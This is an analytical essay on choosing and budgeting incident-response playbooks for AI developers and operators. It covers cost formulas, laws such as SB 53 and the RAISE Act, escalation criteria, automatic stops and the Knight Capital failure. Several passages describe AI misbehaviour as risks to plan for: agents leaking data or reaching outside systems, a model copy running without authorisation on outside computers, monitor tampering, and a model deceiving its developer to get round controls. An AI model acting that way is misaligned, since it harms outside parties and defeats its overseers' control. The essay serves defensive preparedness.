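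An organisation attacked by an agent it never adopted can treat the agent as it would any intruder, so its ordinary procedures should cover most of what it needs. It has to fix the vulnerability, revoke stolen credentials and repair the damage, and it doesn't need to know why the agent acted. TechRadar's contributor himself advises victims to report the event as an intrusion.

His argument about evidence is stronger. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its model had broken into three companies. He says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. With an 84-day delay, a victim would have six days to save its logs from the first day of the breach. After four months, those logs would be gone. A company with a good intrusion procedure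 may therefore have no evidence to investigate. It can fix this by keeping its most important access logs for longer, whatever the agencies recommend to laboratories.

A separate complaint is that the agencies' definition excludes manipulated agents. BeyondTrust's article argues that this distinction is hard to apply because responders seldom know an agent's intent during an incident. They have its identity, its permissions and a record of what it did. That is a good reason not to use the definition to decide which playbook to open, but the definition does not require anyone to do so. The agencies were writing about models that depart from their instructions, and operators can consult the existing guidance on attacks against AI systems for manipulated agents.

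The critics disagree about how well the document covers identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. TechRadar's contributor says that the monitoring practice lists the model, the surrounding software, the machine and the network, but omits identity. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the document's strongest subject, although the document rarely uses the word. Both work for security companies, so neither is neutral. They could both be right. The document recommends revoking credentials after an incident and refers to a CISA-NIST report on protecting identity tokens, but it may say too little about monitoring how agents use those credentials and tokens. Planners who follow it should add that monitoring themselves.

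### Why developers and operators have different coverage

Two organisations responding to the same incident can each have good coverage of actions that the other can't take. Suppose an insurer's AI agent, which runs on a developer's servers, starts emailing customers' medical details to strangers. The insurer can withdraw the agent's access to its records and email, check its logs to see which messages went out, and contact the customers. It can't save the model's weights, and it may not be able to read the agent's reasoning or find out whether the same model is doing this at other companies. The developer can do all three and can also pause the model for everyone, but it can't recall the emails or restore the insurer's records, and it may not know who the customers are.

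An operator can extend its coverage through contracts. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger provisions on notifying customers of incidents and on vendors' responsibilities. A clause isn't enough by itself, so the operator should test it like any other procedure. For example, it could phone the developer's emergency number on a Sunday, ask how to get an agent paused, and note how long it takes to reach someone who can answer.

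Developers depend on operators too. BeyondTrust's article describes a leak at OpenCode, which runs a hosted service. The leak exposed some users' keys to other companies' AI models, and users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to $1,700 in a single night. Only the account holder can revoke such a key with the company that issued it, and the account holder may not know about the leak. OpenCode therefore could not complete the most urgent action, revoking the keys, however good its own procedure was. The October guidance has the same limit. TechRadar's contributor notes that it covers revoking credentials "under the organization's control". For other credentials, a developer's playbook needs a fast way to reach the people who can revoke them.

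A developer that uses its own agents internally has both sets of controls, but different departments may hold them. If the model team can pause an agent and the IT department can withdraw its access, the on-call engineer needs to be able to reach both teams at night. Otherwise the company may take until morning to stop the agent, even if it scores well on every row of its coverage table.

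## Turning the criteria into a shortlist

Planners can combine the four criteria into one figure, the net value of a playbook:

V = p × D × (1 − k) − C

If the scenario occurred, the playbook would prevent a loss of D × (1 − k) beyond what existing procedures would prevent. Multiplying this by p gives the average saving per year, and subtracting the yearly cost C gives the net value, V. If V is negative, the organisation is better off relying on its general response plan for that scenario.

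The formula multiplies p, D and 1 − k, so a playbook saves nothing if any of them is zero. It also counts at most one incident a year. For a scenario that can recur, planners should replace p with the average number of incidents per year, since the playbook saves money each time.

### Five scenarios and a budget

A hypothetical developer has $1 million a year to spend on playbooks and has narrowed its list to five scenarios. An agent might send customers' records to the wrong people. An agent under test might reach somebody else's system. A thief might copy the weights of the developer's best model. A copy of a model might start running, without authorisation, on computers the developer doesn't control. Finally, the model might stop working for customers. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and each scenario happens at most once a year.

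| Scenario | p | D | k | C | Average saving | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Test agent reaches an outside system | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Weight theft | 0.05 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model running on outside computers | 0.02 | 200 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Outage | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Each of the five playbooks is worth more than it costs, but the developer can't afford the $1.95 million needed for all of them. It can afford either the outside-computers playbook alone, for a net value of $2.6 million, or the other four, which cost $0.95 million and have a combined value of $2.39 million. The outside-computers playbook is the better choice, even though it covers the least likely scenario and costs more than the other four together.

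Planners should compare whole sets of playbooks, because the best set may not contain the playbooks that look best individually. Five scenarios give only 2⁵ = 32 possible sets, and ten give 1,024, which is still few enough to check in a spreadsheet.

A manager can use the same spreadsheet to see what a different budget would buy. With $1.3 million, the developer could pair the outside-computers playbook with the one for test agents, for a total net value of $4.4 million. The extra $300,000 would add $1.8 million in net value. Buying all five playbooks would cost another $650,000 and add only $590,000, so the manager could reasonably stop at two if the money had a better use.

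Planners should also ask whether an expensive playbook could be produced more cheaply. If a $500,000 version of the outside-computers playbook delivered 60% of the full version's saving, its net value would be 0.6 × $3.6 million − $0.5 million = $1.66 million. The developer could then add the playbooks for test agents, data leaks and outages and stay within its original $1 million budget. The total net value would be $3.75 million, compared with $2.6 million from the full version alone.

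### Simpler rankings and what they get wrong

Ranking the five scenarios by likelihood alone puts the outage first, but its playbook is worth only $30,000 a year because the developer's staff already know how to restore a broken service. Working down the list, the developer would buy playbooks for the four most likely scenarios and have no money left for the outside-computers playbook.

Ranking by benefit per dollar is more sensible, but here it leads to the same four. The test-agent playbook saves $7 for every dollar spent, the data-leak and outside-computers playbooks $3.60 each, and the other two $1.60 each. A developer that buys the test-agent playbook first has $700,000 left, which isn't enough for the outside-computers one. The method works well when each item is small compared with the budget, so planners can use it for a long list of cheap playbooks, but it can go badly wrong when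 one item is very large. Even with $1.3 million, the developer would have to break the tie between the data-leak and outside-computers playbooks. If it chose the data-leak one first, it would again end up with the same four, which are worth about $2 million less than the best pair.

Many organisations prefer to score each scenario on each criterion and add up the scores. In the next table, 5 means the strongest reason among the five scenarios to write a playbook, and 1 means the weakest.

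| Scenario | Likelihood | Value of preparation | Gap in coverage | Low cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Test agent reaches an outside system | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Weight theft | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Model running on outside computers | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Outage | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The outage now ties with the outside-computers scenario, although the net values of their playbooks differ by a factor of almost 90. When scores are added, a cheap playbook for a likely event can score well even if it would save almost nothing. Planners who want to keep scores can make each extra point stand for a tenfold increase in p, D or 1 − k. Adding the points then gives the same order as multiplying the underlying figures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Planners still have to compare the result with the cost separately.

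A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually with a colour in each cell to show priority. Suppose the developer counts a probability as low if it is under 10% and high if it is over 50%, and counts D as low if it is under $5 million and high if it is over $20 million. A typical grid gives a medium rating to a scenario that is high on one side and low on the other, or medium on both. All five scenarios are therefore rated medium, which doesn't help the developer choose between them.

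Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described this problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. They may give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and they can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On the developer's grid, a scenario with a 9% probability and a D of $19 million would rate low on likelihood and medium on severity, which is a low priority on most grids. A scenario with a 51% probability and a D of $1 million would be a medium priority, even though its expected loss is less than a third as large.

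Cox warned that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI incidents probably follow that pattern, as the five invented scenarios do. He also argued that nobody can allocate money well using a matrix's categories alone, since they don't include what a countermeasure costs or achieves. Planners can still use a matrix to quickly show a board what they have considered, but they should not use it to choose which playbooks to write.

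### Choosing without a probability

Some planners distrust probabilities and prefer a rule that doesn't use them, such as minimising the worst regret. Regret is the difference between the result of the organisation's choice and the result of the best choice it could have afforded, had it known what was coming. If the developer buys the four cheaper playbooks and a model starts running on outside computers, it misses a saving of about $180 million. If it buys the outside-computers playbook and all four other incidents happen instead, it misses a saving of about $24 million. Under this rule, the developer would therefore buy the outside-computers playbook.

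A method that leaves out likelihood would give the same advice even if a scenario had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, when a playbook would be almost entirely a waste.

Regret is more useful if planners apply it to a range of probabilities. If they believe the chance of the outside-computers scenario is between 0.5% and 5%, their largest possible regret from choosing its playbook is 2.49 (at 0.5%, where V is −0.1 and the four are worth 2.39). Their largest possible regret from choosing the four is 5.61, at 5%, so the single playbook is safer. If the range is 0.1% to 2%, the largest possible regret is 3.21 for the single playbook and 0.21 for the four, so the four are safer.

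They can also calculate the probability at which the decision would change. The outside-computers playbook is worth 180p − 1, so it beats the other four only if p is above 3.39 ÷ 180, or about 1.9%. The developer's estimate was 2%. Nobody can estimate the probability of an event like this precisely enough to tell 2% from 1.8%, so the example's result is too close to call. The result would also reverse if D were $188 million instead of $200 million, or if existing coverage were just over 15% instead of 10%.

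The choice is much safer with a budget of $1.3 million, because the pair remains the best option until the probability of the outside-computers scenario falls below about 0.9%, less than half the 2% estimate. A developer in this position would do better to spend a week asking for another $300,000 than refining that estimate.

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) argues that listing scenarios, estimating the probability and impact of each, and ranking the options falls short for anticipating national security crises, though it accepts that the method is attractive because it permits cost-benefit analysis. The criticism is fair for scenarios that nobody has listed, since the formula can't be applied to them, but it is a weaker reason to avoid estimates for the scenarios on the list. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an ideal strategy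 would work in every scenario but most work only in some, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. A developer that can prepare only one playbook has to make that judgement even if it doesn't write down a number.

### When playbooks share steps

Adding up the net values of separate playbooks can overstate or understate what a set is worth. A set costs less than the sum of its playbooks' costs if they share a tool. For example, if the test-agent and outside-computers playbooks each include $200,000 for the same control that revokes an agent's tokens, the two together cost $1.1 million instead of $1.3 million.

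Their benefits may also overlap. Once staff can quickly stop a test agent and others like it, they can handle part of the outside-computers scenario too, so its coverage might rise from 10% to 30%. The second playbook then saves $2.8 million on average instead of $3.6 million. With both effects, the pair is worth 5.7 − 0.8 − 1.1 = 3.8, rather than 4.4. Planners should therefore recalculate k for the remaining scenarios each time they add a playbook.

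One incident may also lead to another. For example, a test agent that reaches an outside system might start a copy of the model there. If the test-agent playbook stops some of these attempts, it makes the outside-computers scenario less likely. Planners should count that benefit only once, either in the D of the test-agent playbook or in a lower p for the outside-computers playbook, depending on how they drew the boundary between the two scenarios.

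Sometimes the most valuable thing to prepare is a single step that several scenarios share, rather than a full playbook. *Project proposal scenario analysis group for AI safety*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests comparing scenarios to find gaps that occur in several of them. In the example, a list of outside contacts might raise the coverage of the data leak, the theft and both runaway-agent scenarios. Planners can add such a step to the spreadsheet as a sixth item, with its own cost and its effect on each k.

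### Harm to people outside the company

The figures above count everybody's losses. A developer that counted only its own losses in D would get much lower values. If it bore $2 million of the $10 million loss when its test agent damaged an outside system, the playbook would be worth $120,000 to it, not $1.8 million. If it bore a tenth of the loss from a model running on outside computers, the playbook for that scenario would have a net value of −$640,000, and the developer would reject it however large its budget. The developer would need to bear at least 28% of the loss for that playbook to break even.

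Companies are therefore likely to prepare too little for the incidents that hurt strangers most. Egan, Michaels and Withers make a similar argument about national security in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. They say private companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentives to manage AI risks in the national interest. Liability, insurance and fear of bad publicity correct some of this underpreparation, but only if victims can find out which company was responsible.

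Planners can reduce the problem by estimating two values of D, one for the company and one for everybody affected, and showing both. If the two values produce different shortlists, an executive has to decide openly whether to spend the company's money on protecting other people. Combining the values into one figure would hide that choice in an assumption.

Some harms are also hard to express in dollars. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that threshold-based frameworks handle property damage and casualties more easily than diffuse harms or harms that fall mainly on marginalised groups. D has the same weakness. If a planner can price a broken database but not the distress of a person whose private messages became public, the database failure will tend to rank higher. She should describe the distress beside the dollar figure so that the people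 making the decision can weigh it.

For similar reasons, no single team should make the decision alone. The engineers who run a system know most about how it fails and how well existing procedures work, but they may be optimistic about their own product. The finance department can check costs. Somebody who isn't responsible for the product's revenue should review D, preferably with advice from customers or outside organisations that the scenario would hurt. An executive who can increase the budget should make the final choice, because the best answer may be to spend more. She should also record why she left out each rejected scenario, so that the next planner knows which assumption to check when a new model arrives.

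Some preparation has to happen in government. A developer cannot order a foreign company to delete a copy of its model, so a large part of the $200 million in the example depends on others. Egan and colleagues recommend that the US government write policy playbooks, separate from incident response playbooks, setting out which legal powers officials could use against various AI risks. Existing powers have gaps. In 2024, for example, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days, but its directives do not bind most private companies. A developer whose estimate of D assumes that officials will force private hosts to act should first find out whether any official has the power to do so.

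### Legal duties as a minimum

A developer must prepare for whatever the law requires, even where V is negative, so it should work out its legal duties before it ranks anything else. It also has to separate duties to plan from duties to report. Planning duties require work before an incident, while a developer can often meet a reporting duty by sending the right facts to the right office afterward.

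California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its planning duty to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. One of the ten is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law defines four kinds:

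- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

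The law therefore requires a response process for these four kinds of incident. It does not require a separate playbook for each, a rehearsal, or any particular method of choosing between scenarios. Smaller frontier developers are not required to plan a response process, but they must also report critical safety incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four definitions. Its amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, goes slightly further on planning by requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. These developers must also give the state three contacts for official inquiries, which is a small practical step. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

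The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the limits were previously ten times higher. These penalties encourage developers to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them. A developer's lawyers may prefer to commit staff to "an appropriate response" rather than to pausing similar agents within ten minutes. The published framework may therefore be much vaguer than the playbook staff need.

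In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for providers of the most advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that signatories can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code's commitment on serious incidents mainly concerns tracking and reporting. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises what a report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. A company can supply these only if it has kept the evidence, so even reporting requires some preparation.

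Most of the code's planning duties come through a separate safety and security framework. METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the requirement for a "high-level description" of how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The template has a separate heading for readiness to respond to serious incidents, which is a sensible place to record the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues add that providers must define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might exceed it. Planners can use that estimate as a deadline for reconsidering scenarios they rejected because today's models couldn't cause them.

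China's September 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI services is the most specific about planning, though it is not a statute. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Providers should have response strategies, detailed management plans, and emergency measures for different categories and levels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated artificial intelligence service* (2025). The guide also recommends a response team, regular training and drills. A provider that wrote a separate plan for every combination of category and level would need 40 plans, so it makes sense to group combinations that call for the same actions. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

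| Text | What it requires or recommends planning | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the response to four kinds of critical incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, described in detail | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code of practice | A framework for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and ways to track serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
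| China's guide | Measures for different categories and levels of incident, a response team, training and drills | Other Chinese regulations require incident reports |

These texts leave out much that a developer should prepare for. In the example, the data leak and the outage would not normally be critical safety incidents in California or New York. Neither would a test agent's attack on an outside system, unless it injured somebody, caused catastrophic damage or involved serious deception of the developer. Yet a playbook for that attack is worth $1.8 million a year. The two states count a theft of model weights only once it has led to death or injury, which is too late to start a response, so a playbook for theft should start when somebody notices the copying.

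A company that reads the minimum too broadly can also leave too little money for better choices. Suppose the developer's lawyers insist on the full $500,000 playbook for weight theft. With a $1 million budget, the developer can still add the playbooks for test agents, data leaks and outages, but it can no longer afford the one for outside computers. California's text would allow the developer to describe its response to a harmful theft more briefly and keep most of the money for the shortlist. The developer should ask its lawyers what would satisfy each duty and weigh anything beyond that against the other candidates.

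### Choosing in advance and escalating during an incident

The eight-criterion test that Gomez and colleagues examined in 2026 serves a different purpose. Its users start with an incident that has already happened, or nearly happened, and decide whether it needs an international response. They go through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion, such as one for military uses, apply?
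3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation before anyone confirms harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, and was that harm severe or catastrophic?
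6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

Depending on the answers, they escalate the incident, issue an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discard it.

Likelihood matters much less at this stage because the event has already occurred. Planning cost no longer matters, since the organisation has either prepared or it hasn't. Severity, spread and irreversibility still matter. A planner who used the eight criteria to choose playbooks could not tell a common problem from a rare one, or an affordable playbook from one that takes the whole budget.

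Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten incidents and asked at which criterion, and on what evidence, it would have triggered. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. One of those three concerned an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. They discarded it because AI had not caused the attack. A developer could still have a strong reason to write a playbook for staff who find a credible threat in a user's conversations, even if such a case needs no international response.

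The test worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role. It worked less well for harms that build up from many small events. At one point, users of the Grok chatbot were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which might have counted as only moderately severe. The case led to escalation once the assessors grouped the images. But neither this case nor one about psychological harm to chatbot users reached the "severe" level in any category of the severity scale, so the result depended partly on judgement. The sample is also small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some incidents differently.

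Planners can still borrow from Gomez and colleagues' test when they write a playbook's triggers. The test justifies acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The third criterion is a good one to copy, because a developer may see somebody steal its weights without ever learning what the thief does with them. In the California and New York laws, only the definition about a model that deceives its developer applies before harm is confirmed.

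One proposal for slow harms is to watch for an abnormal change in their rate. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A playbook that started whenever any user showed such signs would always be running, but a developer could start one if the share rose to, say, 0.1% for two weeks in a row. This gives a gradual harm a definite starting point, though it requires reliable measurements over a long period. Developers also hold most of the data, so a company that sets its own baseline could choose one it will rarely exceed.

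Gomez and colleagues include speed of spread in the test's sixth criterion instead of giving it its own, because they argue that it affects how urgent an incident is but not whether to escalate it. Speed matters much more when choosing playbooks, because if a failure does its damage within seconds, the money may be better spent on an automatic stop than on a playbook.

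## Failures that move faster than people can respond

A playbook that people carry out helps only if they can finish the steps before the damage is done. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A better-written playbook won't help in those cases, so planners have to decide what a machine may stop without human approval.

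### Two times to compare

Planners can find these cases by comparing the time to irreversible harm with the response time. Both begin when the failure starts. The time to irreversible harm ends at the point after which no response can undo the main damage, and the response time ends when the organisation has stopped the failure.

A failure can become irreversible long before the damage is complete. If an agent emails medical records to a stranger, the patients may suffer for years, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the message is sent. A failure can also stay reversible for longer than staff fear. If an agent deletes a database and the company keeps backups for seven days, staff have seven days to restore it, provided the agent can't reach the backups.

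A response has four steps. Somebody has to detect the failure, assess what it is, authorise a response and act. An invented company might need these times:

| Step | Improvised | Playbook run by people | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Assessment | 70 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Authorisation | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | None: given in advance |
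| Action | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Total | 180 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 minute |

In November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and advised organisations to designate the people who may contain an attack. At this company, that advice could cut the 50 minutes to 35. But attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to research by the security company Elastic, which MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites. (Elastic sells faster detection.)

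*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for automated security work, dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, nobody can review each action in time, so the organisation must either authorise that class of actions in advance or not automate it. Planners should use the whole response time in this calculation, because a ten-minute review takes seventy minutes if it takes an hour to reach the reviewer.

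### How speed creates and then destroys the value of a playbook

Suppose a failure does $10,000 of damage at once, the damage doubles every d minutes, and it stops at $100 million because there is nothing left to lose. After t minutes the loss is

L(t) = $10,000 × 2^(t/d), up to $100 million

The damage reaches the limit after log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings. The table shows the loss under each response, using the total times above.

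| Damage doubles every | Improvised | Playbook run by people | Automatic stop | Saving from the human playbook (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $80,000 | $18,000 | $10,100 | $62,000 |
| 30 minutes | $640,000 | $32,000 | $10,200 | $608,000 |
| 10 minutes | $100 million | $320,000 | $10,700 | $99.7 million |
| 5 minutes | $100 million | $10.2 million | $11,500 | $89.8 million |
| 1 minute | $100 million | $100 million | $20,000 | $0 |
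| 3 seconds | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

When the damage doubles every hour, even a team that improvises does fairly well, so a playbook adds little. When it doubles every 10 minutes, a playbook prevents almost all of the loss. When it doubles every minute, the damage reaches its limit in about 13 minutes, before a team following the playbook has detected the failure.

The human playbook saves the most when damage doubles about every 13.5 minutes, and it saves nothing when the doubling time is below about 3.8 minutes. A less than fourfold increase in a failure's speed is therefore enough to take the playbook from most valuable to worthless.

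Shortening the human response reduces the loss in only part of this range. Giving the on-call engineer authority to act at once would remove the 15 minutes needed for authorisation. This would cut the loss from $10.2 million to $1.3 million with doubling every 5 minutes, but leave it at $100 million with doubling every minute.

Real damage may grow steadily instead of doubling, or happen all at once. An automatic stop that takes a minute can't recall a payment that an agent made in the first second. In such cases, the operator can try to delay the point at which the harm becomes irreversible. If the operator holds large outgoing payments for an hour, a team that needs 50 minutes to respond can cancel them all, but every honest supplier has to wait too.

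### What speed does to the four criteria

Estimates of both likelihood and speed go out of date when models change. According to CISA's alert, attackers' AI tools exploit the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques, but faster and against more targets. A planner might therefore list the right scenario with the right probability and still choose the wrong response. If a new model works twice as fast and cuts the doubling time from 5 minutes to 2.5, the human playbook's saving falls from $89.8 million to nothing, even though the failure is no more likely.

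Planners now need a separate value of D, the saving from preparation, for each kind of response. With doubling every minute, D is zero for the human playbook and $99.98 million for the automatic stop. If planners are unsure about the speed, they should calculate the loss at each plausible speed and average the losses. For example, if doubling every 10 minutes and doubling every minute are equally likely, the human playbook saves an average of $49.8 million. A planner who instead used the average doubling time, 5.5 minutes, would get $94.5 million.

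Preparing an automatic stop takes less writing and more engineering than preparing a human playbook. A human playbook may include the instruction "withdraw the agent's permissions if it behaves oddly" and leave the engineer to judge what is odd. An automatic stop needs a number that a program can check, a sensor that measures it, a control that works without the agent's cooperation, and tests that show all three still work after each change. Checks also slow down normal work. In tests of *AIR* (2026), a system that builds incident response into an agent's own sequence of steps, a rule check added processing time even to a safe task.

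A human procedure can lose all its coverage when a failure speeds up. Suppose the company already has a procedure that takes 60 minutes. If the loss doubles every 10 minutes, the procedure holds it to $640,000, which saves 99.7% of what the 50-minute playbook would save. That percentage is the procedure's coverage, k. If the loss doubles every minute, it reaches $100 million, and k is zero compared with the automatic stop. A coverage table therefore needs a column for how much time the team has.

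### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One well-documented fast failure happened at the trading firm Knight Capital, although it involved ordinary software rather than AI. On 1 August 2012, the firm's system for sending orders to the stock market malfunctioned, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the account below comes from its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

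Knight had written new code for a programme starting that morning at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied it to seven of eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched the old function on. The old function also no longer had the feature that stopped it once an order was filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own and traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes.

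Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

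The firm had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Staff had to watch the monitoring tool, which did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight ended the 45 minutes with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold. If those positions built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

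The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. In the SEC's view, the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

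A human playbook could have saved Knight a great deal. The loss averages about $10 million a minute, so if it grew evenly and a playbook had led staff to disconnect the system after 10 minutes, Knight would have lost about $100 million. That still leaves a far larger loss than an automatic limit might have allowed. (The estimate is rough, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.)

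Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems used leftover test data to generate prices for real trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. A planner who grouped scenarios by the response they need would have put both failures in one family, "a system sends orders it shouldn't", and might have built one way to stop any failure in it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the agency had brought under its rule on controls for market access.

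### What a machine may stop without asking

People still make the decision behind an automatic stop, but they make it in advance. In what Ghanem calls an "action envelope", an accountable person sets out which actions a machine may take at speed and within what bounds, and staff audit a sample of those actions afterwards. The main test for including an action is whether the organisation can reverse it soon enough to tolerate a mistake. An action that fails this test has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

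By this test, a machine could block a suspicious source for a limited period, because the block expires by itself. It could isolate a live server only if the organisation had tested an automatic way to restore it. An AI developer might likewise let a program suspend an agent's write access for 30 minutes, but keep a person in charge of deleting the agent's work. Only people should change the bounds. Ghanem's framework is a reasoned proposal, and trials have not shown that organisations that follow it lose less.

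The test leaves one difficult case, in which a failure moves too fast for people and the only effective response is irreversible, such as wiping a server to destroy a stolen file before the thief downloads it. Ghanem's rule would not let the machine take that action. The operator would then have to slow the failure down or keep the file off that server, and should identify that need during planning.

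Planners should also separate stopping an agent from repairing the damage. In the tests in *AIR*, containing an incident and restoring the agent's environment typically took about as long as the agent's own work. An automatic stop can therefore be very simple, and the repair can wait until somebody has looked at what happened.

The stop also has to cover failures of the monitor that triggers it. According to The Vanguard USA, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA calls for shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This prevents an agent from running unmonitored, but it also means the agent stops whenever the monitoring software crashes.

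### How many false alarms are worth it

A false alarm stops a healthy system, and its cost belongs in the planning cost. If an automatic stop halts a product wrongly 20 times a year and each stoppage costs $50,000, the false alarms cost $1 million a year. If the stop would avoid a $200 million loss, it is worth having when

p × $200 million > 20 × $50,000

or when the yearly probability p is above 0.5%. An operator could easily reject such a stop because staff remember all 20 interruptions and have never seen the disaster.

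The simple calculation slightly overstates the stop's value. Engineering and testing might add $400,000 a year in costs, which raises the threshold to 0.7%. If the stop also works only 80% of the time, the threshold is about 0.9%. Planners should also count only the savings beyond what a human playbook would achieve. If a human playbook would already avoid $150 million of the loss, the stop saves at most another $50 million, and p has to exceed 2% to cover the cost of false alarms alone.

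A more sensitive trigger catches more failures but also stops more healthy systems. Suppose the setting above, with 20 false alarms a year, catches 90% of real failures, and a more sensitive one catches 99% but causes 100 false alarms. The second setting costs another $4 million a year and avoids another $18 million of loss when a failure occurs. The extra cost is justified only if p is above 22%, so most operators should accept that the trigger will miss some failures.

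*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a rough idea of the trade-off in security work between containing attacks quickly and containing more of them. It simulates responses to 73 attack cases from a two-day run, using a language model's verdicts on each case. When a human reviewed every alert, the simulated response contained 32 of the attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the program isolated a user or machine if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alerts the model judged harmless, and left the rest to a human. This version contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes.

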